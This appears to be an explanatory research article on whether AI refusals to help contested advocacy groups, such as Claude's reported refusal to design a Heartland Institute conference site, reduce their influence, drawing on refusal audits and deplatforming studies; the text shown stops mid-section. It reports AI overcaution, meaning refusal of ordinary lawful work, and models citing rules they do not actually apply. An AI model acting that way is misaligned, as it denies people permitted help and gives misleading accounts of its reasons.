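# Does refusing AI help to contested advocacy groups reduce their influence or backfire?

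## What does it mean to withhold AI help from a group?

AI assistants such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT do ordinary office work on request, such as drafting letters, editing reports, writing code and designing web pages. An AI refusal occurs when an assistant turns down a request, or when the company behind it bars a user or a kind of use. Many refusals concern requests that would be dangerous whoever made them, such as a request for instructions to make a weapon. Others concern routine work that is refused because the client is a contested advocacy group, meaning a lawful organisation whose message many people consider false or harmful.

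No published study appears to have directly tested whether such refusals make a group less influential. Researchers have studied related events, mainly social media bans and the withdrawal of web hosting or payment services. How well their findings apply to AI depends on what a group loses in each case.

### The Heartland refusal

Donald Kendal, who directs the Emerging Issues Center at the Heartland Institute, described a refusal of this kind in a June 2026 column for the conservative outlet Blaze Media. A colleague who works on the institute's websites was using Claude to design one for its climate conferences and asked for ideas on how to increase Heartland's branding on the site. In the reply Kendal quotes, Claude described Heartland as known for promoting climate change denial and declined to help "even as a design task" because doing so would end up "making climate misinformation more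 polished and persuasive". Claude offered to help if the site had a different purpose.

Heartland is an Illinois think tank, founded in 1984, that rejects mainstream climate science. A key goal is to "challenge the narrative that the world faces a climate ...", according to CBS News' *EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin tells climate skeptics to "celebrate vindication"*. Since 2008 it has hosted the International Conferences on Climate Change, which PBS's *In Shift, Key Climate Denialist Group Heartland Institute Pivots to Policy* describes as a gathering of the most prominent opponents of the prevailing science.

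The account of the refusal comes from Heartland itself and is second-hand, since Kendal is describing a colleague's session. The column omits the model version, which matters because models change between versions. It also omits the full transcript, which matters because Claude drew its conclusion about the site "based on context", making the earlier messages relevant. Kendal does not say whether the colleague took up Claude's offer to clarify. Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly. It wrote in *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) that it wants Claude to be "a useful tool for political conversations", so it may not have wanted this refusal.

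Kendal complains that AI companies can now "choose winners and losers". In Kendal's view, a group without these tools falls behind at best and fails at worst, much as a newspaper would if the power company cut it off for its editorials. Kendal and Claude take opposite positions on what ought to happen, but both assume that the help would have made a real difference to how many people Heartland reaches or persuades. Neither offers evidence for that, and it is not obvious. The colleague may have finished the branding by hand the same afternoon, and the refusal prompted Kendal to write about it.

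### Audience, services and labour

A company can withhold an audience, a supporting service or productivity help from a group. "Deplatforming" means removing a person, group or site from a service it uses to reach an audience, so the word is a poor description of an AI refusal, though it suits a social media ban.

When a platform bans an account, the account's posts immediately stop appearing in followers' feeds and in recommendations to strangers. Fewer people see the message, and if some of those who miss it would have believed it or acted on it, the messenger loses influence. A ban is less effective when followers care enough to look for the messenger elsewhere. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2024), in *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them*, suggest that this depends on how people found the messenger. Someone who came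 across the broadcaster Alex Jones by chance on Twitter will probably not go looking for him after a ban, while someone who sought him out on Parler, a lightly moderated network popular on the American right, probably will. This is a conjecture, but it fits the common-sense view that most of the audience a mainstream platform supplies comes across the messenger by chance.

When a web host drops a customer, the site goes offline for everyone, including its most loyal readers. This happened to Parler in January 2021, when Amazon's hosting business dropped it. When a payment company drops a group, the site stays up but donations stop arriving. Any loss of influence then has to come through the budget, as the group can afford fewer staff or advertisements and so puts less material in front of fewer people. In both cases the damage lasts only until the group finds a replacement.

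The chain from refusal to lost influence is even longer for productivity help, meaning help with ordinary work such as drafting, design, coding, research and administration. When an assistant declines a task, the group may drop it, do it by hand, pay a freelancer, reword the request or open a rival assistant. The group's output suffers only if the replacement is slower, more expensive or worse. Even then, the group loses influence only if the poorer output reaches fewer people or persuades fewer of those it reaches. A plain conference website may well draw as many visitors as a well-designed one if they come because they already know the speakers.

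A ban takes away an audience that a group already has, whereas a refusal affects only material the group has not yet made and leaves its followers, mailing lists, broadcasts and friends in office where they were. In April 2026, for example, Lee Zeldin, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, gave the keynote at Heartland's conference, which the institute's online programme, the Climate Realism Show, reviewed in episode 198, Heartland Institute's *Conference Rattles Climate Activists*. The refusal became public in June. By 18 September the show had reached episode 217, which the blog Watts Up With That? announced in *Live At 1PM ET* (2026), and in November the institute published a column on the conservative site RedState, *Greta's Still Concerned About Climate Change, but No One Cares* (2026). The channels kept running at much the same pace. This does not prove that the refusal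 did Heartland no harm, since the conference site might have been better with Claude's help, but Heartland did not lose access to an audience.

The refusal Kendal described also covered only a single task within a conversation. A provider that closed a group's account would take away far more labour at once, and a two-person group that leaves nearly all its writing and coding to AI would be hurt more than an institute with a staff. Even then, the group would keep its existing audience. The ban studies therefore probably overstate the direct harm that an AI refusal can do to most groups.

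### What there is to measure

Studies of bans and withdrawals track several outcomes, and a ban can push them in different directions.

Reach is how many people see or seek out a messenger's content. On a single platform, researchers count views, followers, posts or shares. These counts miss activity on other sites, which matters when studying someone who has just been banned from a platform. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues instead use Google searches for a person's name and views of their Wikipedia page. Neither source belongs to the platform that imposed the ban, and both include people who look without posting. But a search may come from an opponent or a journalist. Google also adds random noise to its figures, which makes them unreliable for little-known names, so the researchers had to leave those people out. Many advocacy groups would be too obscure to study this way.

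Another outcome is the tone and beliefs of the followers who remain. Researchers often use a toxicity score, a software rating of how rude or hateful a text is. The score is a rough measure of tone and a poor measure of belief, because people can express extreme views politely. A ban could shrink an audience while making the remaining followers more extreme, and view counts would show only the drop in audience size.

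Migration is the movement of users or activity from one service to another after a ban. They often move to an alternative platform, a less moderated service that accepts banned users, such as Gab, BitChute, Gettr or Voat. Researchers who study one site without measuring migration may conclude that activity has stopped when it has only moved elsewhere.

Influence is the change a messenger makes in what people believe or do. The dispute over Heartland is about this outcome, which is by far the hardest to observe. Reach is a stand-in for it, sometimes a bad one. Zeldin was one listener at a Heartland conference, but earlier that year his agency had revoked the 2009 finding on which federal climate rules rested. According to CBS News, he told the audience that they had been "on the front lines" against the finding from the start. A conference with a few hundred guests may in this way have more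 influence than a video with a million views, but a politician's thanks to a friendly crowd do not establish that the crowd changed the policy.

### How researchers estimate the effect of a ban

The obvious way to judge a ban is to compare a messenger's reach before and after. The trouble is that reach moves for other reasons too. Interest in politics falls after an election, for instance, and banned and unbanned commentators both lose readers. Difference-in-differences deals with this by comparing the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated one over the same period. Here is an invented example, in thousands of searches a month:

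| | Before the ban | After the ban | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned commentators | 100 | 60 | −40 |
| Commentators not banned | 50 | 45 | −5 |
| Difference | 50 | 15 | −35 |

The banned group fell by 40, from 100 to 60. The others lost 5 without any ban, so the method assumes that the banned group would also have lost 5 and ended at 95. It ended 35 below that, so the estimated effect is −35. The bottom row gives the same answer, since the gap between the groups narrowed by 35, from 50 to 15. The two groups need not start level, which is much of the method's appeal.

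This calculation depends on the parallel-trends assumption. *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) defines this as the assumption that the average gap between the groups would have stayed constant if nobody had received the treatment. In the example, the banned commentators would have stayed 50 ahead without the ban. If they were already losing popularity and would have dropped to 75 anyway, the ban caused a further drop of only 15, and the calculation overstates its effect by 20.

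The estimate also depends on whether we compare absolute or proportional changes. The unbanned group lost 5 searches, a tenth of its total. If the banned group would also have lost a tenth without the ban, it would have ended at 90, and the effect is −30 instead of −35. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues use logarithms of attention, which assumes equal proportional changes. That is the more natural choice when some people in the data are a hundred times as famous as others.

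Researchers can check whether the gap was steady in the months before a ban, but not whether it would have stayed steady afterwards, because nobody observes what the banned commentators would have done without the ban. *Fused Extended Two-Way Fixed Effects for Difference-in-Differences With Staggered Adoptions* (2023) warns that trends which ran parallel before a treatment may still diverge afterwards. How researchers account for this can change a study's result. For example, *Investigating Impacts of Health Policies Using Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2023) examined whether an online consultation system changed how many antibiotics doctors prescribed. The usual check of earlier trends found no problem, but when the researchers assumed that the slight drift from before adoption would have continued in a straight line, the effect was no longer statistically significant in any later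 period.

A good comparison group is also hard to find for people whom platforms ban, because they are unusual. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare people already banned with people banned later, who are at least also the sort of person platforms ban. For example, the comparisons for the British far-right activist Jayda Fransen include the American conservative activist Tom Fitton, who was banned many months after her.

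Timing remains a problem, because platforms usually ban people when they are already drawing unusual attention. Twitter, Facebook, YouTube and Instagram all suspended Donald Trump's accounts shortly after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, so any change in attention to him that month reflects the attack as well as the suspensions. The data of Horta Ribeiro and colleagues show that this pattern is general. The two groups moved in parallel until the month before a ban, when attention to the person about to lose an account jumped. Because scandals fade, a study that used that month as its baseline would find a steep fall afterwards even if the ban did nothing. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues therefore use an earlier month.

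They also argue that any remaining bias would make them underestimate the ban's effect. A scandal can only add to later attention, they reason, so if attention falls, the ban must have reduced it by at least the amount they estimate. This is persuasive for searches and page views, though not conclusive, since a scandal may also end the television invitations that kept a name in circulation. The argument does not hold for other outcomes. In 2012 Heartland put up a billboard that likened believers in man-made global warming to the Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski. It soon lost an estimated $825,000 in expected donations, several directors and almost all of its Washington branch, according to *The Heartland Institute*, a profile by DeSmog, a site critical of the institute. If a social network had banned Heartland the same week, a study of its donations would have counted the losses from the billboard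 as an effect of the ban. Comparing Heartland with other think tanks would not have corrected this error, because they had not had a similar scandal.

AI refusals should suffer less from this problem, because a group can ask for branding ideas at any time, including when no scandal is in the news. But there is no list of cases. Platform bans of well-known people have a public date and get press coverage, whereas a refusal stays in a private conversation unless the user publishes it. Users who publish refusals probably see some advantage in doing so, so a collection of known cases would lean towards groups with a reason to complain and an outlet for the complaint.

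## When do AI systems refuse advocacy work, and whose?

Most refusals happen in private conversations, so nobody outside the AI companies can count them. Outsiders can read the companies' published rules, and they can audit a model by sending it many near-identical requests and counting how often it declines. The rules let advocacy groups get help with most ordinary work. In audits, models still refuse some lawful political work, at rates from zero to more than half depending on the model and the request.

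### What the companies' rules forbid

OpenAI has the most detailed rules on campaigning, and they apply to individuals as well as registered campaigns. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibit using its models to produce or distribute "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. That covers campaign emails, texts, robocalls, social media posts and messages tailored to particular audiences, even if a person reviews them before they go out. The restrictions also prohibit using the models to decide which voter or donor should get which message, or to run a campaign chatbot that talks to the public.

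OpenAI lets campaigns use its models for the work behind their messages, including writing internal memos, summarising polls, planning events, writing code and handling compliance. Campaigns may also get help with a speech or slogan that a person will deliver. OpenAI repeated this position on 20 October, two weeks before the US midterm elections, in an update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). It says it aims to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI. The rules are the same for good and bad causes.

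A think tank's conference website promotes no candidate, party or ballot measure, so these campaigning limits do not apply to it. OpenAI also prohibits lobbying but does not define it alongside the campaigning rules, so a group that wants help with a letter to a legislator cannot tell whether the ban covers it. OpenAI's wording on campaigning has also been inconsistent. In *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, Bernard (2026) pointed out in June that the company's formal policy banned all political campaigning, while its election statement banned only campaigning at scale.

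Before the 2024 US election, Anthropic (2024) told users that Claude could not promote a specific candidate, party or issue, and an archived version of its rules extended this to advocacy for any "position". Taken literally, that ruled out most of what any advocacy group publishes. Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* has no such ban. Its political rules mostly concern deception, such as fake personas, hidden sponsorship, networks of supposedly independent websites and misleading claims about candidates or voting. Anthropic also says it does not categorically exclude any industry or line of business.

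Two of Anthropic's clauses could still apply to a contested advocacy group. One forbids users from creating or spreading false or misleading information about science, medicine or health. This could plausibly cover an article that misstates climate data, but applying it to the size of a logo on a conference page would be a stretch. The other forbids "material support" for organisations associated with violent extremism, terrorism or hateful behaviour. Whether that clause applies depends on who the customer is, whatever the task, and people disagree about which lawful groups count as hateful.

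The remaining large providers' policies cover politics in less detail. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* bars misleading claims about democratic processes or harmful health practices when the user means to deceive, so a group that sincerely believes its message does not seem to violate it. Meta forbids "disinformation" made with its Llama models, but Bernard found no published election safeguards for its Meta AI assistant. xAI's Grok now comes under SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which has no rule specific to campaigns or elections. It prohibits deceptive impersonation, fake accounts and forged endorsements, and otherwise aims to maximise the user's control.

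None of these rules clearly forbids designing a website for a lawful group with unpopular views. A model that declines such a task is probably doing so because of its training. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits the company has trained for since early 2024, including a commitment not to produce rhetoric that could "be used for political ads or propaganda". A model trained on that trait may turn down persuasive work that the *Usage Policy* permits. Anthropic revises the traits regularly, so current models may not have this one.

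### Opposing sides of an issue

In the same post, Anthropic reported an audit using 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mainly from US politics. The prompts in each pair were requests for the same kind of work from opposing political positions, for example on Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. The tasks included persuasive essays, stories, jokes and summaries of the evidence for a view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses of six models and counted a response as a refusal if the model declined to help.

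Refusals were uncommon. Among the published figures, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had the highest rate at 9%, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 at 5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 3%. Grok 4 almost never refused. These rates combine both sides of each pair, so they do not show whether a model refused one side more often. Anthropic's separate score for even-handedness is a better indication because it compares how much help the two sides received. Llama 4 Maverick scored 66% and GPT-5 scored 89%, while the other four models scored between 94% and 97%. But a model can score badly by giving one side a thinner answer without refusing either, and Anthropic did not say which side tended to get less help.

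Bernard questions whether refusals belong in a measure of bias, since a model that declines to discuss a topic with either side treats them alike. That is a fair point about bias, but both sides still go without the help.

Anthropic was testing its own product with its own model as the grader, which could have biased the results, so it repeated part of the grading with OpenAI's GPT-5. The two graders' refusal scores correlated at 0.82, so the broad pattern probably does not depend on using Claude as the grader. The more serious limitation here is that the prompts were single short requests to argue or analyse, rather than office tasks for a named client.

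Results for newer Claude models support the same conclusion. In Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards*, published in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 95% and 96% on even-handedness. The post gives no refusal rate for those paired prompts. In a separate test of 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign content, Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%, or about one mistake, so the models refused almost none of the legitimate requests. Kendal's column about Heartland appeared less than three months later. The test results don't contradict the column if the legitimate requests came from users with unremarkable causes, but Anthropic does not say whether any of those requests mentioned a contested group.

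### The target of the criticism

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) compares how models respond to the same tasks when the target of criticism changes. The Board is an independent body, funded by Meta through a trust, that reviews Meta's content decisions. In March 2026 it asked ten models from six companies to make a protest flyer and write a satirical limerick about leaders and institutions in ten countries. Five of the countries (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) either have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The Board sent its requests from Australia, where the flyers would have been legal.

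On average, the models refused 14% of the requests about permissive countries and 34% of those about restrictive ones. These figures come from about 4,000 of the study's 13,524 responses, because only two of its seven prompts asked for critical material. The Board also counted a neutral or flattering flyer as a refusal.

The averages conceal very large differences between models:

| Model | Refused, permissive countries | Refused, restrictive countries |
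|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

These figures come from the main text of the Board's report. A separate table on Taiwan conflicts with them for five models, apparently because its labels are out of order, but the Claude rows are unaffected. Although Taiwan is a democracy with strong protection for speech, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% of the requests about it, compared with 47.5% of those about the other four permissive countries.

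Anthropic had tested the same two Claude models a few months earlier and reported refusal rates of 3% and 5%. Part of the gap may come from the set-up. Anthropic included its app's system prompt, which precedes every conversation and tells Claude to be politically even-handed. The Board reached the models through developer services, with only a short instruction to be helpful and do as the user asked. The tasks also differed, and in the Board's study nearly all the models that refused anything refused flyers more often than limericks. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes cited the use of flyers in protests as a reason. A refusal rate measured on one task and set-up is therefore a poor guide to another, and neither study shows how often Claude declines to lay out a conference website.

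Public complaints about AI refusals, including Kendal's, often come from American conservatives, but the people who would lose most under the Board's test are exiles and human rights campaigners who oppose authoritarian governments. The Board gives the example of demonstrators in Brisbane who want to protest against events in China or Saudi Arabia, a cause few Australians would call harmful. These demonstrators get less help than people protesting against a democracy.

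The Board also warns that a model's stated reason for refusing does not reliably explain why it refused. In the Board's transcripts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four of five requests for flyers against the Turkish president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and at one point stated that it could not target any political figure, "regardless of country". But it produced all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited a general rule against attacking world leaders when it refused a flyer about Xi Jinping, but made every flyer requested about the leaders of the five democracies. If those rules had caused the refusals, they would have blocked the other flyers too.

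This weakens the main evidence in the Heartland case. Claude told Kendal's colleague that the work would make climate misinformation more persuasive. That may be why it refused, or it may be a plausible explanation for a refusal that something else in the conversation triggered.

### The identity of the user

Groups that ask for help often say who they are, which may affect how models respond. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) varied the description of the user while keeping the question the same. They took questions from national election surveys on subjects such as abortion, immigration and climate policy, and put one of 2,700 invented biographies before each. Each biography combined a political ideology (liberal, conservative or neutral) with a race, gender, age and level of education.

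Most of the models rarely refused anyone. Apart from Meta's Llama models, every open-weight model, meaning one that anybody can download and run, declined less than 1% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna declined 2.4% of the time, with no large gap between liberals and conservatives. Three models did show a clear gap on the first attempt:

| Model | Conservative user | Neutral user | Liberal user |
|---|---|---|---|
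| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.5% | 11.9% | 16.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 13.5% | 7.0% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (an older model) | 34.6% | 33.3% | 21.2% |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite seldom refused outright but often discussed the issue without giving the rating the researchers asked for. It left out the rating for 47% of conservative users and 37% of liberal ones.

Some models do decline more often for conservatives, and since the questions were identical, the biography must be responsible. But Claude Haiku 5.5 also declined more often for liberals than for people with neutral politics, so any declared ideology seems to have made it more cautious. The subject mattered even more, as it refused 72% of the questions about abortion and 2.5% of those about the war in Ukraine.

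The questions also asked the model for its own position on a five-point scale. Declining to take a side on abortion is different from declining to proofread a newsletter, and the Oversight Board's results suggest that the two kinds of refusal follow different patterns. The models in that study refused to give opinions on leaders and governments 41% of the time for both groups of countries, but they refused to write flyers and limericks far more often for the restrictive countries. The answers to the five-point questions are therefore not good evidence that Claude Haiku 5.5 would turn down a quarter of a conservative organisation's office work.

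Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that when the models did answer, their answers shifted towards the politics in the user's biography, whether conservative or liberal, in every model with enough data. A group that announces its views may therefore get more refusals from a few models and answers closer to its own views from nearly all of them.

### The missing test

The Heartland dispute calls for a test that changes only the organisation's name and keeps an ordinary task the same, but no published audit appears to have done this. Anthropic changed the position that a prompt argued for, the Oversight Board changed the target, and Macmillan-Scott and colleagues changed the politics of an individual. A study could find no bias in any of these respects and still miss a model that refuses to help a particular think tank.

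Research on hateful content already offers a way to test whether refusals depend on the group named. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) wrote 800 prompts and inserted 41 demographic groups into each, producing 32,800 prompts. The versions of each prompt differed only in the group named. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B all refused some groups more often than others. They were more likely to refuse requests for abuse aimed at Mexicans than at Canadians or the French. Those prompts were malicious, so the models should have refused them all, and the group named was the victim. A test for advocacy work would use harmless requests and vary the group the work is for.

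An auditor could test what triggers refusals by writing fifty routine requests, such as making a logo more prominent, shortening a newsletter or repairing a donation form, and varying the client. The client could be Heartland, a contested group on the left, an invented organisation, or a think tank of Heartland's size that accepts mainstream climate science. Some versions would add a sentence about the client's beliefs. If a model refused an invented group with Heartland's views as often as it refused Heartland, the views would be the trigger. If it helped the invented group but refused Heartland, the trigger would be the name and whatever the model had learned about it.

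The auditor should also vary the task, because a model might fix Heartland's donation form but decline to write its opinion pieces. Some trials should include earlier messages about the project, since those may have mattered in the Heartland case.

The test would need many requests, because refusals of routine work are probably rare. If a model declined 2% of requests from an uncontroversial group and 6% from a contested one, an auditor would need about 370 independent requests for each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the standard formula. The requests would need to vary in wording, because the result of repeating a single prompt might depend on a quirk of its phrasing. Comparing four organisations on ten models would take about 15,000 requests, only slightly more than the Oversight Board sent.

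Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Refusal Is Not Scored* that bias audits often discard refusals before scoring the remaining answers, which hides any difference in who gets refused. In one of their tests, Llama 3.1 8B refused 58 of 60 requests about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans. Scoring the refusals too did not help, because the scoring tools that could tell biased answers from unbiased ones mostly rated a polite refusal as unbiased, which made the group refused more often look better treated. When the software failed to recognise curly apostrophes, it missed 20 refusals containing "can't", which hid most of the gap by lowering the ratio between the two groups' refusal rates from 1.76 to 1.15.

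Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate for each group separately, with another category for answers that come with a disclaimer. An audit of advocacy work should also have people grade the finished work without knowing which client it was for, because a test that counted only refusals would miss a model that agrees to design Heartland's website and does it badly.

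## Does removal from a platform shrink a messenger's audience?

A platform ban directly takes away a messenger's audience, so bans are the clearest test of whether withholding something from a messenger reduces its reach. Bans do reduce the reach of well-known individuals, with public interest in them usually falling within months and staying lower for at least a year. Researchers know much less about the effect on banned organisations, or about how much influence banned people and groups lose along with the attention.

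### Search interest after 165 bans

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues assembled the largest collection of cases. It covers 165 bans by Twitter, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube between 2016 and 2021, affecting 101 people, including Alex Jones and the British commentator Katie Hopkins. The researchers found the bans by searching the titles of Reddit posts for phrases such as "banned from", then confirmed each one in news reports. They tracked attention for twelve months before and after each ban, using people banned later as the comparison group.

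Attention jumped in the month of the ban and then declined steadily. After a year, Google searches were 63% lower than the comparison group's trend predicted, with a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 75%. Wikipedia page views were 43% lower, with an interval of 24% to 57%. The interval is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, so even its low end is a loss of about a quarter of page views. The two measures are not independent, because many Wikipedia readers arrive from Google.

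Comparing banned people with those banned later could be misleading if the two groups were at different stages of their careers. If someone banned in 2018 peaked that year while someone banned in 2021 was still gaining an audience, the second person's growth would make the first person's decline look too steep. But Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found very similar falls when they left out the comparison group and compared attention to each person before and after the ban, so growth among the people banned later cannot explain much of the result. The falls could still reflect a tendency for platforms to ban people at their peak, though attention to the two groups had moved in parallel for most of the year before.

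It is harder to tell how much influence was lost with the searches. Many of the missing searches may have come from people who saw an outrageous post and wanted to know who wrote it. If so, few of them were likely to become supporters, and influence would have fallen by less than the 63% drop in searches. If the missing searches came mainly from curious newcomers, the ban cut off future supporters, and the loss of influence could be larger, though slower to appear.

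### Who loses the most

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether some bans reduce attention more than others. The figures below are differences between groups, with 95% intervals in brackets. For example, −59% means attention was 59% lower than it would have been if the ban had affected that group as much as it affected everyone else.

| Characteristic | Difference in searches | Difference in Wikipedia views |
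|---|---|---|
| High attention a year before the ban | −59% (−73% to −38%) | −34% (−48% to −15%) |
| Banned for misinformation or manipulation | −60% (−82% to −8%) | −49% (−68% to −19%) |
| Banned for hate, harassment or incitement | −20% (−57% to +51%) | −21% (−47% to +18%) |
| Temporary ban | +13% (−46% to +135%) | −5% (−37% to +41%) |

According to the study's results section, the effect of a ban is significantly stronger for people who had more attention beforehand. The introduction describes the effect on these people as "roughly 60% lower", which is easy to misread. Hendrix (2024), in *Deplatforming Reduces Overall Attention to Online Figures*, took this to mean that bans affect famous people less.

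For example, if a ban cuts a lesser-known person's searches from 100 to 50, a famous person's would fall from 100 to about 21, which is 59% less than 50. These numbers are probably close to the real ones. If the overall fall of 63% is an average of the two groups on the study's logarithmic scale, weighted by group size, then searches fell by about 50% for lesser-known people and 79% for famous people.

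"Famous" here means the top third by attention, who averaged about 13,000 Wikipedia views a day. The rest averaged 100. Some people could have been in the top third only because of an unusually busy month, and attention to them would then have fallen even without a ban. To reduce this risk, the researchers ranked people by the attention they received twelve months before the ban and measured the fall from three months before it.

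The larger fall for people banned over misinformation is the most relevant result for contested advocacy groups, but it is less certain. It is based on 23 bans, which the model appears to compare with 26 bans for miscellaneous or unclear reasons, and the interval for searches nearly includes zero.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that temporary bans work about as well as permanent ones and suggest that platforms consider using them, but the data are too imprecise to establish that the two are equally effective. The interval for searches is consistent with attention after a temporary ban being anywhere from about half to more than twice the level after a permanent ban. The effect of a ban also did not clearly differ between politicians, media figures and internet personalities. The 2025 journal version adds that bans from several platforms reduce attention further, as one would expect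 if each platform had supplied some of the audience.

### Three influencers banned from Twitter

Searches show the overall change in interest but not what happened on the platform. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Deplatforming as a Moderation Strategy on Twitter*, Jhaver, Boylston and colleagues (2021) studied Twitter activity before and after the bans of Jones, the far-right commentator Milo Yiannopoulos, and Owen Benjamin, a comedian who promoted anti-Semitic conspiracy theories. They collected more than 49 million tweets from the six months on either side of each ban. They used interrupted time series analysis, which fits a trend to the period before an event and estimates how far later figures depart from it.

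They also compared each man's account with a similar one that Twitter had not banned: the Drudge Report for Jones, Steven Crowder for Yiannopoulos and Gateway Pundit for Benjamin.

| Banned person | Followers | Fall in tweets about him | Fall relative to the unbanned account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Jones | 899,000 | 87% | 64% |
| Milo Yiannopoulos | 338,000 | 90% | 81% |
| Owen Benjamin | 123,000 | 98% | 79% |

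The last column is the better estimate because it allows for changes that affected similar accounts at the same time. Jhaver and colleagues acknowledge that the match is loose, since two of the three unbanned accounts they used for comparison belong to news sites. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues instead used people whom platforms banned later. These comparison groups have different weaknesses, and both studies found large falls.

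Conversation about Jones on Twitter fell partly because users no longer had an account to reply to. Tweets that tagged his account dropped from about 520 a day to 3. Opponents who had been demanding a ban also stopped once they got one. Both changes reduced conversation about Jones without reducing his number of potential supporters.

Jhaver and colleagues came closer to measuring influence when they tracked 20 words and hashtags associated with the three men's ideas. They estimated that use of 13 fell after the bans and use of seven rose. Some of these estimates depend heavily on the projected trend. Tweets containing #qanon8chan fell from 159 a day to 58, yet the estimated effect was a 90% increase, presumably because use of the hashtag was already declining and the projected decline was even steeper. This part of the study is weak evidence that the ideas became less popular, because it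 had no comparison group and many of the terms were widely used by people who had never followed the three men.

The researchers also followed about 9,000 supporters, mostly people who had tweeted about one of the men at least ten times before his ban. The typical supporter's total tweeting fell by 9% for Jones, 10% for Yiannopoulos and 19% for Benjamin. Their severe toxicity scores fell by 1% to 13%. Among Jones's 2,935 supporters, 1,234 tweeted significantly less, but 934 tweeted significantly more.

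The ban may not have caused all of this decline. People chosen because they were active in one period are likely to be less active in the next, just as a shop's biggest customers this month will on average buy less next month. Comparing them with equally active followers of an unbanned influencer would have shown how much of the decline to expect without a ban, but Jhaver and colleagues made such comparisons only for tweets about the influencers.

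### Twitter's January 2021 suspensions

Twitter suspended about 70,000 accounts, including Donald Trump's, after the attack on the US Capitol. McCabe and colleagues studied the effect in *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (*Nature*, 2024). They followed more than 500,000 users through the 2020 election season (Miller and Hendrix, 2024, *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol*). Only 1,361 of these users lost their accounts (Scimex, *Mass Twitter bans after January 6 riots reduced misinformation*).

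The share of tweets linking to misinformation fell sharply right after the suspensions. Part of the drop came from the loss of posts by the suspended users, whom Twitter had chosen because they were among the worst offenders. Their followers also shared less misinformation because they had fewer such posts to pass on, and other frequent sharers left Twitter voluntarily. The change among followers shows that a ban can reduce a message's reach well beyond the banned account.

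But the attack may explain part of this change. Some followers may have stopped sharing claims about a stolen election because the violence shocked them, or because Joe Biden was about to take office. Misinformation sharing fell straight after the 2016 election, but after the 2020 election it stayed fairly high until 6 January. This comparison shows that something changed in January 2021, but not how much the suspensions contributed. McCabe and colleagues said they could not reliably estimate the size of the suspensions' effect.

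In *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* (2025), Buntain and Snegovaya tried to separate the effect of Twitter's suspensions from the effect of the news. They matched Twitter users who had taken part in a survey with Reddit users who had behaved similarly before the attack. Both groups lived through the same events, but only one was on the site where the suspensions took place. Posting by politically moderate users declined on both sites, so Twitter's suspensions are unlikely to explain that decline. Only the most ideologically extreme users showed some reduction in activity specific to Twitter. The suspensions may therefore have had a narrower effect than Twitter's figures alone suggest, although people use the two sites differently and may have reacted differently to the same news.

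Evidence on vaccine misinformation is less favourable to bans. Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*, analysed more than 400 million tweets posted between February 2020 and December 2022. After the same January suspensions, the targeted groups of accounts tweeted less about vaccines, but their tweets spread further relative to their follower numbers and linked to less reliable sources. Over the longer period, vaccine-sceptical communities' share of the vaccine tweets in the sample rose from about 25% to about 60%, and retweets of their posts rose from roughly one per 500 followers to one per 200.

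Broniatowski and colleagues avoid causal language because vaccines were also reaching the public during these months, which gave sceptics more to talk about. The suspensions may have slowed the rise. Still, the result is compatible with the other studies. The community of the most prominent American vaccine sceptics produced a smaller share of tweets than expected from earlier trends, while other sceptical communities grew. A ban can shrink one messenger's audience while similar messengers take over spreading the message. This would matter more for a cause with many advocates, such as climate scepticism, than for a performer whose main product is his own personality.

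### Casual and committed audiences

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conjecture that the attention a messenger loses after a ban comes mostly from people who would have come across the messenger by chance. If so, bans should reduce the number of newcomers much more than the core following.

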